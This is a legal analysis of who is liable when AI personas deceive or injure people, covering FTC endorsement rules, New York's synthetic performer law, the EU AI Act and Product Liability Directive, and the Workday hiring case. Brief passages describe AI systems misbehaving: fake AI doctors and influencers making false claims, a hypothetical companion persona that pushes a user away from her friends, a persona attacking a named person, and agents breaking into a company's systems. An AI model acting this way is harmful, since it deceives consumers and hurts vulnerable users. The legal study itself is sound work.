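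The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. That amount dates from January 2025 and still applies because the government cancelled the usual inflation adjustment for 2026. The White House's Office of Management and Budget explains this in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Courts can impose the penalty only for knowing violations, but under the FTC Act they can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

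FTC staff say that the Commission specifically drafted the ban on testimonials from people who don't exist so that it would not outlaw virtual influencers altogether. The important word is probably "misrepresents", which would cover a generated mother of three who poses as a real customer but not a character whom everyone knows to be virtual. If either of them describes using a product, the testimonial is still false.

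The knowledge test is easier to meet for virtual influencers than for human ones. A brand can say it believed a human influencer who claimed to have used a cream for six weeks, but it can hardly say the same of a character it knows is computer-generated.

The rule covers false accounts of experience but not insincere opinions, so it may allow "I adore this cream" even though it prohibits "it cleared my skin". It also does not require influencers to disclose payment, which section 5 of the FTC Act still governs. Like the Act, the rule gives consumers no right to sue.

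### New York's disclosure law

New York requires some advertisers to disclose that a performer is artificial, even if everything in the advertisement is true. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind.

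The duty in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) falls on anyone in the business of selling a product or service who "produces or creates" an advertisement for it, provided they have actual knowledge that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. A synthetic performer is a digital creation meant to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

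The actual knowledge requirement is stricter than the FTC's "should have known" test and gives a careless brand some reason not to ask how an agency made its video. The law also exempts audio advertisements, the media that carry advertisements, and promotions for films and games in which the performer also appears. It gives private individuals no express right to sue, so the state's attorney general or another authority will probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*.

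An older part of the same section, first passed in 1965, lets a publisher or broadcaster ask a dealer who places an advertisement for its true name and business address, and whether it is acting for someone else. Answering falsely is a misdemeanour. This is a simple way to trace an advertisement to a principal and needs no new technology, but nothing obliges the publisher to ask, and it is unclear whether a social network counts as a publication under this provision.

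The Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry body, adopted guidelines in 2021 that require a virtual influencer to tell consumers prominently that they are not interacting with a real human. India's consumer protection authority can fine endorsers for misleading advertisements and ban them from making endorsements for up to a year. Banning a virtual character would achieve little unless the order also covered the studio behind it, because the studio could otherwise replace the character with a new one.

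### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

According to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a breach of Part 465 in only one case by December 2025, against a company called Growth Cave. That month it sent warning letters to ten companies. It also set aside its earlier settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews, and found that the company was not responsible for any fake ones.

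In April 2026 the FTC brought a case much closer to that of a virtual influencer, against TruHeight, a company selling supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots posing as real people had praised it on Facebook and Instagram. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that TruHeight allegedly bought more than 150 of these fake profiles.

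The FTC brought the case against the company and its two owners, not against whoever had built or run the bots. Commissioners Ferguson and Meador noted that the complaint accused both owners of controlling or taking part in the company's actions. The final order, which the FTC announced as a settlement, requires the three to pay $750,000, although Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* puts the judgment at $4 million. In FTC settlements, such a difference usually means the defendants could not afford the full sum.

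On 11 May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service for allegedly inventing local repair businesses and giving them five-star reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that both plaintiffs are seeking penalties under Part 465 and that Minnesota filed a similar suit.

No FTC case over a virtual influencer's endorsement seems to have followed by early December, although there are many possible targets. MediaPost reports that in July the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans.

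### One face cream and five companies

Suppose a skincare brand hires an agency to promote its cream in the United States. The agency hires a studio that owns Petra Lind, a virtual influencer with a realistic face. The studio uses a rented language model to write her posts and publishes them on a social platform. One post reads, "Six weeks of this cream and my eczema is gone." It does not disclose that it is paid for or that Petra is artificial, and the brand has no evidence that the cream treats eczema.

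| Company | Section 5, as the Guides interpret it | Part 465 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | Liable for the eczema claim and the hidden payment | Liable if it knew or should have known the testimonial was false | Liable if it made the advertisement and knew Petra was synthetic |
| Agency | Liable if it should have known the claim was deceptive, or directed posts that hid the payment | Liable if it wrote or sold the testimonial | Probably not liable, since it does not sell the cream |
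| Studio | Probably liable in the endorser's place | Liable as creator or seller of the testimonial | Probably not liable, for the same reason as the agency |
| Model provider | Very unlikely to be liable | Very unlikely to be liable | Not liable |
| Platform | Usually protected by Section 230 | Not liable, since it is not promoting its own product | Exempt |

The brand is the obvious defendant under federal law. New York's law is less certain to apply to the brand, which paid for the advertisement but hired a studio to make it. The 1965 provision covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" causes an advertisement to appear, while the new one covers only a seller who "produces or creates" it. A brand could argue that the legislature chose the narrower words on purpose. A court might well reply that commissioning an advertisement counts as producing it, since otherwise any seller could avoid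 the law by hiring a studio.

The model provider's position is more debatable than the table suggests. In 2023 the FTC agreed that a company that provides production services without developing the content is not an intermediary under the Guides. That description fits a camera crew better than it fits the provider, whose model wrote the false sentence about six weeks. Given the Rytr decision, however, the current FTC is unlikely to pursue the provider.

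If the campaign had 30 posts and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million under federal law and $146,000 under New York's. A court would probably order much less than the federal maximum, since it has to consider factors such as the company's past conduct and ability to pay.

### Personas without a findable sponsor

When a persona sells its own goods, the FTC has no separate sponsor to pursue or to use as a starting point. An endorsement must appear to come from someone other than the advertiser, and FTC staff don't require influencers to disclose that a brand is their own if it is obvious. Section 5 still prohibits lies in a seller's own advertising, but the FTC again has to find out who runs the account. If the persona has a shop, the payment company should know who receives the money. A cryptocurrency token is harder to trace because a wallet doesn't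 have to be linked to a name, and the token's creator may have no connection with the persona, as was probably true of the RATHBUN token.

Affiliate schemes are an intermediate case. A seller offers a commission to anyone whose link leads to a sale, often without telling them what to write. Under the Guides, a blogger who reviews coffee makers independently but earns such commissions must disclose them. An AI agent could publish thousands of reviews on the same terms, including reviews of products that nobody has tested. The FTC expects the seller to train and monitor members of its network, even if it never ordered or saw the reviews.

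A company that organises an affiliate scheme can be liable for its affiliates' deception if it knew about the deception and had the authority to control it. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held an affiliate network liable on this basis for fake news sites that its affiliates used to sell weight-loss products. The organiser also has to pay its affiliates, so it should hold bank or other payment details that could help a claimant trace whoever runs the agent.

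The main difficulty with sponsors abroad is enforcing the law against them. FTC staff advise that US law applies to a London video blogger whose sponsored videos will foreseeably affect American consumers. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* warns that New York's law may cover any advertisement that could reach a New Yorker. But a supplement seller with no American office or assets can ignore a penalty and return under another brand. The platform that sold it advertising space is easier to pursue. In September 2026 the FTC began considering a rule that would require platforms to act against advertisements that impersonate others, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Such a rule might not cover an AI-generated doctor that does not impersonate a specific person.

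### Paying for harm outside advertising

The shopkeeper could use a sponsor rule if a rival repair shop had paid for Marla Quill's post. The Guides give the example of an exterminator who buys fake negative reviews of competitors. Such reviews can be deceptive under section 5 even though they are not endorsements. The shopkeeper cannot bring a section 5 case herself, but as a competitor she could sue the rival for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, which does not require her to prove intent or carelessness. She would have to prove that the rival paid for the post, but would not need to know who ran the account.

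Most of the harm in the earlier cases involved no such sponsor. Nobody seems to have paid MJ Rathbun's operator to attack Scott Shambaugh, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't promoting anything. Lawmakers could try to extend the rule to anyone who funds a persona, but American constitutional law protects other speech more than advertising. Holding a funder liable without proof of fault for a false statement in a political or personal dispute would conflict with the Supreme Court's limits on defamation suits. The FTC has no power over political advertisements, so its rules would not reach a campaign group that paid a persona to lie about a candidate.

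The duties to instruct, monitor and correct could be more useful outside advertising than the rule about payment. If the shopkeeper sued Marla Quill's operator for negligence, her lawyer could point out that the FTC already expects a skincare brand to monitor the influencers it pays and stop their false claims. That standard would not bind the court, but the operator would have to explain why a persona that writes about named local businesses needs less supervision than one that promotes skincare.

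## One persona, several companies: European rules on providers, fine-tuners and deployers

A company that trains an AI model may never hear of an app that somebody else builds on it, and the app's users see only the company that sold it to them. When such an app injures someone in Europe, the two most important laws are the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act sets duties for the companies in the supply chain and lets authorities fine them. The directive determines which of them must compensate the injured person.

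Suppose Company A trains a language model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Company B fine-tunes the model into Juno, a companion persona that remembers its users and usually tries to keep them talking when they want to leave. Company C launches Juno under its own brand in an app store in January 2027. Hanna, who lives in Germany, talks to Juno for hours every night, and Juno encourages her to stop seeing her friends. By summer she has depression, which her psychiatrist attributes largely to the app.

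### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a model separately from any system that contains it. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. (The Act uses "operator" for everybody in the chain, including importers and distributors, which is much wider than the usual sense of whoever configures a persona and sets it running.)

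Company A is the provider of the model. C is most likely the provider of the system, since it had Juno developed for sale under its own brand. Hanna is not a deployer because she uses Juno privately, but a care home that put Juno on its residents' tablets would be one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this division between upstream and downstream companies, and one exception to it. If A had explicitly excluded the European market, the duties for the model would pass from A to the company that brought the model there.

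A must keep documentation of its model and have a copyright policy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, although most of the documentation duties don't apply to open models unless they are among the most powerful. C must make sure users know they are talking to an AI. That duty began in August 2026, as did the duty to label AI content, which *Neue Gesetze im August 2026* (Bast, 2026) lists among the month's new rules for German businesses. The Act also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, though Hanna's loneliness may not fall into any of those three categories.

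The Act's demanding rules cover high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit scoring. Companion apps are not listed as high-risk, but Juno would be high-risk if B had trained it to interview job applicants. Its provider would then have to manage risks, test the system and build in logging and human oversight. An employer using it would be a deployer and would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

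Article 25 prevents companies from avoiding a provider's duties by taking over somebody else's system. It applies only to high-risk systems. A company becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
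- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

If C bought B's interviewing persona and sold it as its own, C would become the provider, and B would have to give C the necessary information and technical access. If C merely rebranded a companion that B already sold, Article 25 would not apply, and it is less clear that C would be a provider.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026.

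None of this gives Hanna any money. She can complain to a national authority, which can fine C up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the fine goes to the state.

### The one-third rule for fine-tuners

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), B became a model provider by changing A's model only if the change was significant. The Commission measures significance by computing power. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

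Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Suppose A trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. B then trains all of those parameters on 100 million tokens of companion dialogue three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. Suppose also that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour.

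| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | $333,000 |
| B's fine-tuning | 300 million | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | $20 |

B would need almost 17,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Because B trains the same 8 billion parameters as A did, we can compare their compute by counting training tokens. B would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 500 million conversations of 10,000 tokens each.

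A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risks. B's fine-tuning would use less than 1/2,000 of even the lower threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects fine-tuners to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

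Compute is a poor measure of the change that hurt Hanna. B spent $20 turning a general assistant into a companion that discourages its users from seeing friends, while a company that spent $400,000 improving the same model's Finnish would become a provider. That company's duties would cover only its own modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It would have to document its Finnish texts, but nobody would have to document B's dialogue.

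### Who counts as Juno's manufacturer

Hanna's claim for compensation depends on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. She has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive covers software whether it runs on her phone or in the cloud, and it counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury.

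A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after release. If C advertises Juno to lonely people, C is unlikely to succeed in using Hanna's loneliness as a defence.

C is a manufacturer because it puts its brand on Juno, even if it wrote none of the code. It is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in, so Hanna can sue it over a fault that began with A or B. B is liable too, whether it counts as the developer of the persona or of its main component.

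Under the directive, a company also counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. This rule doesn't refer to computing power. Where safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. B's $20 of training could meet both conditions, although A may have foreseen that people would make companions from its model.

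A's open licence complicates this. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and A's licence allows anyone to modify the model. If that general permission counts as consent, the rule on modifiers doesn't apply to B, and A loses the defence that the defect arose only after release. The directive's preamble suggests otherwise, since it does not treat merely making integration possible, or not prohibiting it, as consent. But a licence that expressly permits changes goes somewhat further, and the courts will have to decide whether it amounts to consent.

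A has two other defences. A component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the original model, given the same messages, encourages people to see their friends, A can argue that the defect began with B.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that published a model for research would have a good case for this exclusion. A company would have a weaker one, because the directive treats a free product as commercial if the company supplies it in the course of business. In the blog post *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian businessman who builds his own software tools, says he thinks the exclusion would not cover a free tool on his company's website, but he isn't certain. Licences for open weights often restrict use, and a model with such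 a licence may not count as open-source software. If A is exempt, C is still liable for the model inside Juno.

If a European court awards Hanna €60,000 against B and C, she can collect all of it from either one, so she doesn't bear the loss if the other is bankrupt. B and C have to settle their shares between themselves. In Florida, where Garcia sued Google as a component maker, each defendant usually pays only its own share.

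### One month to name a supplier

Hanna's task is simple if C is a German company. It is harder if C operates from outside the EU and the app's page shows only a brand name and a contact form. She could then sue C's importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If C had neither, she could sue a fulfilment service provider, meaning a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packing, addressing and dispatch. But a downloaded app doesn't need packing or dispatch, so there may be no such provider to sue.

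If no responsible company in the EU can be found, the directive lets Hanna ask the distributor to name one, or to name the distributor that supplied it with the product. She can make this request without a court order or proof that Juno was defective. If the distributor doesn't give a name within one month of receiving her request, it is itself liable for her injury.

If the app store is a distributor and her request arrives on 1 September 2027, it has until 1 October to answer:

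| The store's answer | Result |
|---|---|
| C's importer or authorised representative in the EU | Hanna claims against that company, and the store is not liable under this rule |
| The distributor that supplied the store | Hanna can send that distributor the same request, with another month to answer |
| Only C, at an address outside the EU | The store is probably liable, since C is neither in the EU nor the store's distributor |
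| No answer | The store is liable |

A store that buys apps and resells them is a distributor, or perhaps the importer, and an importer is liable whether or not it names anyone. Most app stores will say that they only run a marketplace where C sells to Hanna. The one-month rule applies to a marketplace if consumers can make contracts with traders on it and it meets a condition from the EU's Digital Services Act. The condition is that the marketplace presents the product, or enables the sale, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its authority or control, is supplying the product.

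A page with "sold by C" in large letters would help the store avoid liability. If the store puts Juno in its own subscription bundle, bills Hanna in its own name and mentions C only in small print, she has a good argument that the store should answer her request or pay. Under the rule, a store can therefore either make the seller obvious or be ready to identify a responsible company quickly.

That is much easier for a victim than a canary search or an American subpoena. The Digital Services Act requires larger marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents, so the store should usually have C's details. The store can protect itself against the third answer in the table by requiring foreign sellers to appoint a representative in the EU before it lists their apps.

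But the store only has to give her a name. It complies even if the European representative it names has just €1,000 in the bank. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but it doesn't require them to.

### The evidence Hanna can demand

Hanna may have her chat history, but she doesn't know how B trained Juno. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose what they hold. She might ask C for complaints from other users, and B for the dialogue it trained on and any tests with distressed people. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to present the material in an understandable form, which helps if the evidence is millions of lines of log files. Each defendant has to disclose only evidence at its own disposal,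 so Hanna has a reason to sue B as well as C.

The court presumes that Juno was defective if a defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if Juno obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Hanna could therefore argue for the presumption if she can show that Juno broke the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The Digital Omnibus has delayed the same advantage for people injured by high-risk systems.

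Causation will be harder for her to prove, because people become depressed for many reasons and C will ask about all of them. If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Another presumption covers technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. She then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with records showing that her symptoms began before she installed the app.

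She has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company she can hold liable. If a company hides, the three years don't start for a claim against it until she could reasonably have identified it. A separate limit normally ends her claim ten years after the product reached the market.

### Losses and countries that the directive doesn't yet cover

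The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover reputational harm or purely financial loss, so, like American product liability, it would not help the shopkeeper. If Juno had talked Hanna into buying a worthless cryptocurrency, Hanna could not recover her savings either, but she could recover wages she lost because of her depression.

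The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). For example, if the owner of an app from 2025 replaces its model in 2027, the app could come under the new rules.

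Many member states are late in writing the directive into national law. Around August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only first steps and five with no visible progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to ask a court to interpret existing national law as generously as its wording allows, or sue the state for its delay.

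National laws will also differ on a defence that matters for AI. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. B might argue that no known test could show that training on affectionate dialogue would turn Juno against its users' friends. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence, except for genetic engineering, and that Finland will continue to exclude it. On the same evidence, B could therefore escape liability in Germany but be held liable in Finland.

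### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have left each country's rules on negligence in place and made them easier to use against companies that provide or use AI. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have covered any loss that national law recognises, including financial loss and discrimination, and companies as well as individuals could have relied on it to bring claims.

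Its main tool was a presumption of causation. A claimant would first have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed the causal link between the breach and the output, which is hidden inside the model. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before the claimant sued.

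The proposal would probably have helped the shopkeeper less than its name suggests. Marla Quill is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove, and the shopkeeper would still have had to find the operator and prove that he was careless. The proposal would have been more useful to a rejected job applicant who knows the employer but can't see why its software turned him down. The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and fault claims in the EU still depend on each country's rules of proof.

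### When an American vendor may be its customers' agent

Derek Mobley is one such applicant. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he is a Black man over forty with a disability who applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

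American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define an employer to include its agents. Mobley argues that Workday became the employers' agent when they handed it part of the work of hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue the claim that Workday's software put some groups at a disadvantage. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

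Claimants mostly use agency law to hold a principal liable for what its agent did. Here the statutes make the agent itself liable. The alleged agent is the company Workday rather than its software, so the ruling doesn't contradict the Restatement's position that a computer program can't be an agent.

The judge limited the theory to vendors that take part in deciding whom to hire. The blog Law and the Workplace describes her example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter applicants in a discriminatory way. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. Software that only makes recommendations is harder to classify. Chang would look at whether recruiters really consider the recommendations or almost always accept them. An outsider can seldom find this out before the vendor discloses its records.

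A more basic objection is that an agent works under its principal's control, and employers can't see inside Workday's software. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, overrule a result or end the contract. That seems right for large employers. A small employer that doesn't know why the software rejected somebody has the same formal rights but can do little with them except end the contract.

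If C supplied the interviewing version of Juno to American employers and let it reject applicants by itself, C could be the employers' agent. On Chang's account, A would not be liable as an agent, because publishing weights creates no agency relationship with whoever uses them. Hanna could not use this theory, since discrimination law doesn't cover companion apps. The European directive, by contrast, would cover her depression but not an applicant's lost job.

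No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the newly amended claims proceed. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions, describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them for itself. If the judge agrees, applicants may have to sue in much smaller groups, which few could afford.

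### Contracts that move the loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses. Suppose Hanna collects her €60,000 from C. B promised C an indemnity for harm caused by the fine-tuning, but capped it at €15,000, a year's fees. C gets €15,000 back and bears the other €45,000. A's licence disclaims all liability, as open licences usually do. If B has gone bankrupt, C may recover almost nothing.

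These arrangements bind only the companies. The directive forbids any contract term that limits a company's liability towards the injured person, so a clause in Juno's terms of use capping damages at the subscription price would not bind Hanna. But the directive lets C give up its right to recover from B if B is a small enterprise, which in EU law means one with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover or assets. A start-up can use this to supply a big company without risking bankruptcy over one injury, provided the big company agrees.

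Workday negotiates indemnities with its more than ten thousand customers. Chang says such contracts answer the complaint that agency liability would cripple the software industry, because the law decides who is liable to the applicant, and the vendor and employer can then divide the cost. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* predicts that the case will lead to disputes over these clauses and to claims against the employers. Fellows advises employers to check what their vendors promise about bias testing and whether they have a right to audit. An audit could help C more than an indemnity, since it might reveal the problem with Juno before Hanna installed it.

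### When every log looks normal

A, B and C form a fixed chain, but suppose C rebuilds Juno so that it chooses agents from other companies as it goes along and passes tasks to them. A user with bipolar disorder writes that he can't sleep. Weeks earlier, he had told Juno that he had stopped taking his medication. Juno asks one company's agent to summarise the stored information about him, a second company's for advice, and a third company's to check that the advice is safe.

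The summary leaves out the medication. The second agent suggests staying up later for a few nights, a recognised treatment for insomnia that can set off a manic episode in someone with this condition. The third agent receives only the advice and approves it. Each company can produce a log in which its own agent acted reasonably. The cause becomes visible only when somebody compares the logs and notices that the summary omitted the medication.

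Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that current law isn't ready for such chains. American rules on component makers are written for components that somebody chose in advance, but here Juno chose them while running. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy applies to all four companies but doesn't settle which of them should pay. C may not even know which agents Juno called. Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues propose would show which agents took part, but not what one of them failed to pass on.

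The Product Liability Directive solves part of this. The user can claim against C by showing that Juno as a whole was unsafe, without proving which agent failed. C will object that it never agreed to using these particular agents. A court could answer that C agreed when it let Juno choose from a catalogue. The missing record matters much more if C has no money, because the user must then show that one of the other companies supplied a defective component. It also matters to C if C pays and wants to recover the money.

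Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording the agent's identity, developer, instructions and output. Technical standards for such records already exist, but no law requires companies to use them. The records would reduce privacy, since several companies would be storing what a sick man wrote. She suggests several possible rules for dividing the loss. One is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. C would then have to pay for the bad advice unless it could show where the mistake arose, so it would have a strong reason to refuse agents whose makers won't share their logs.
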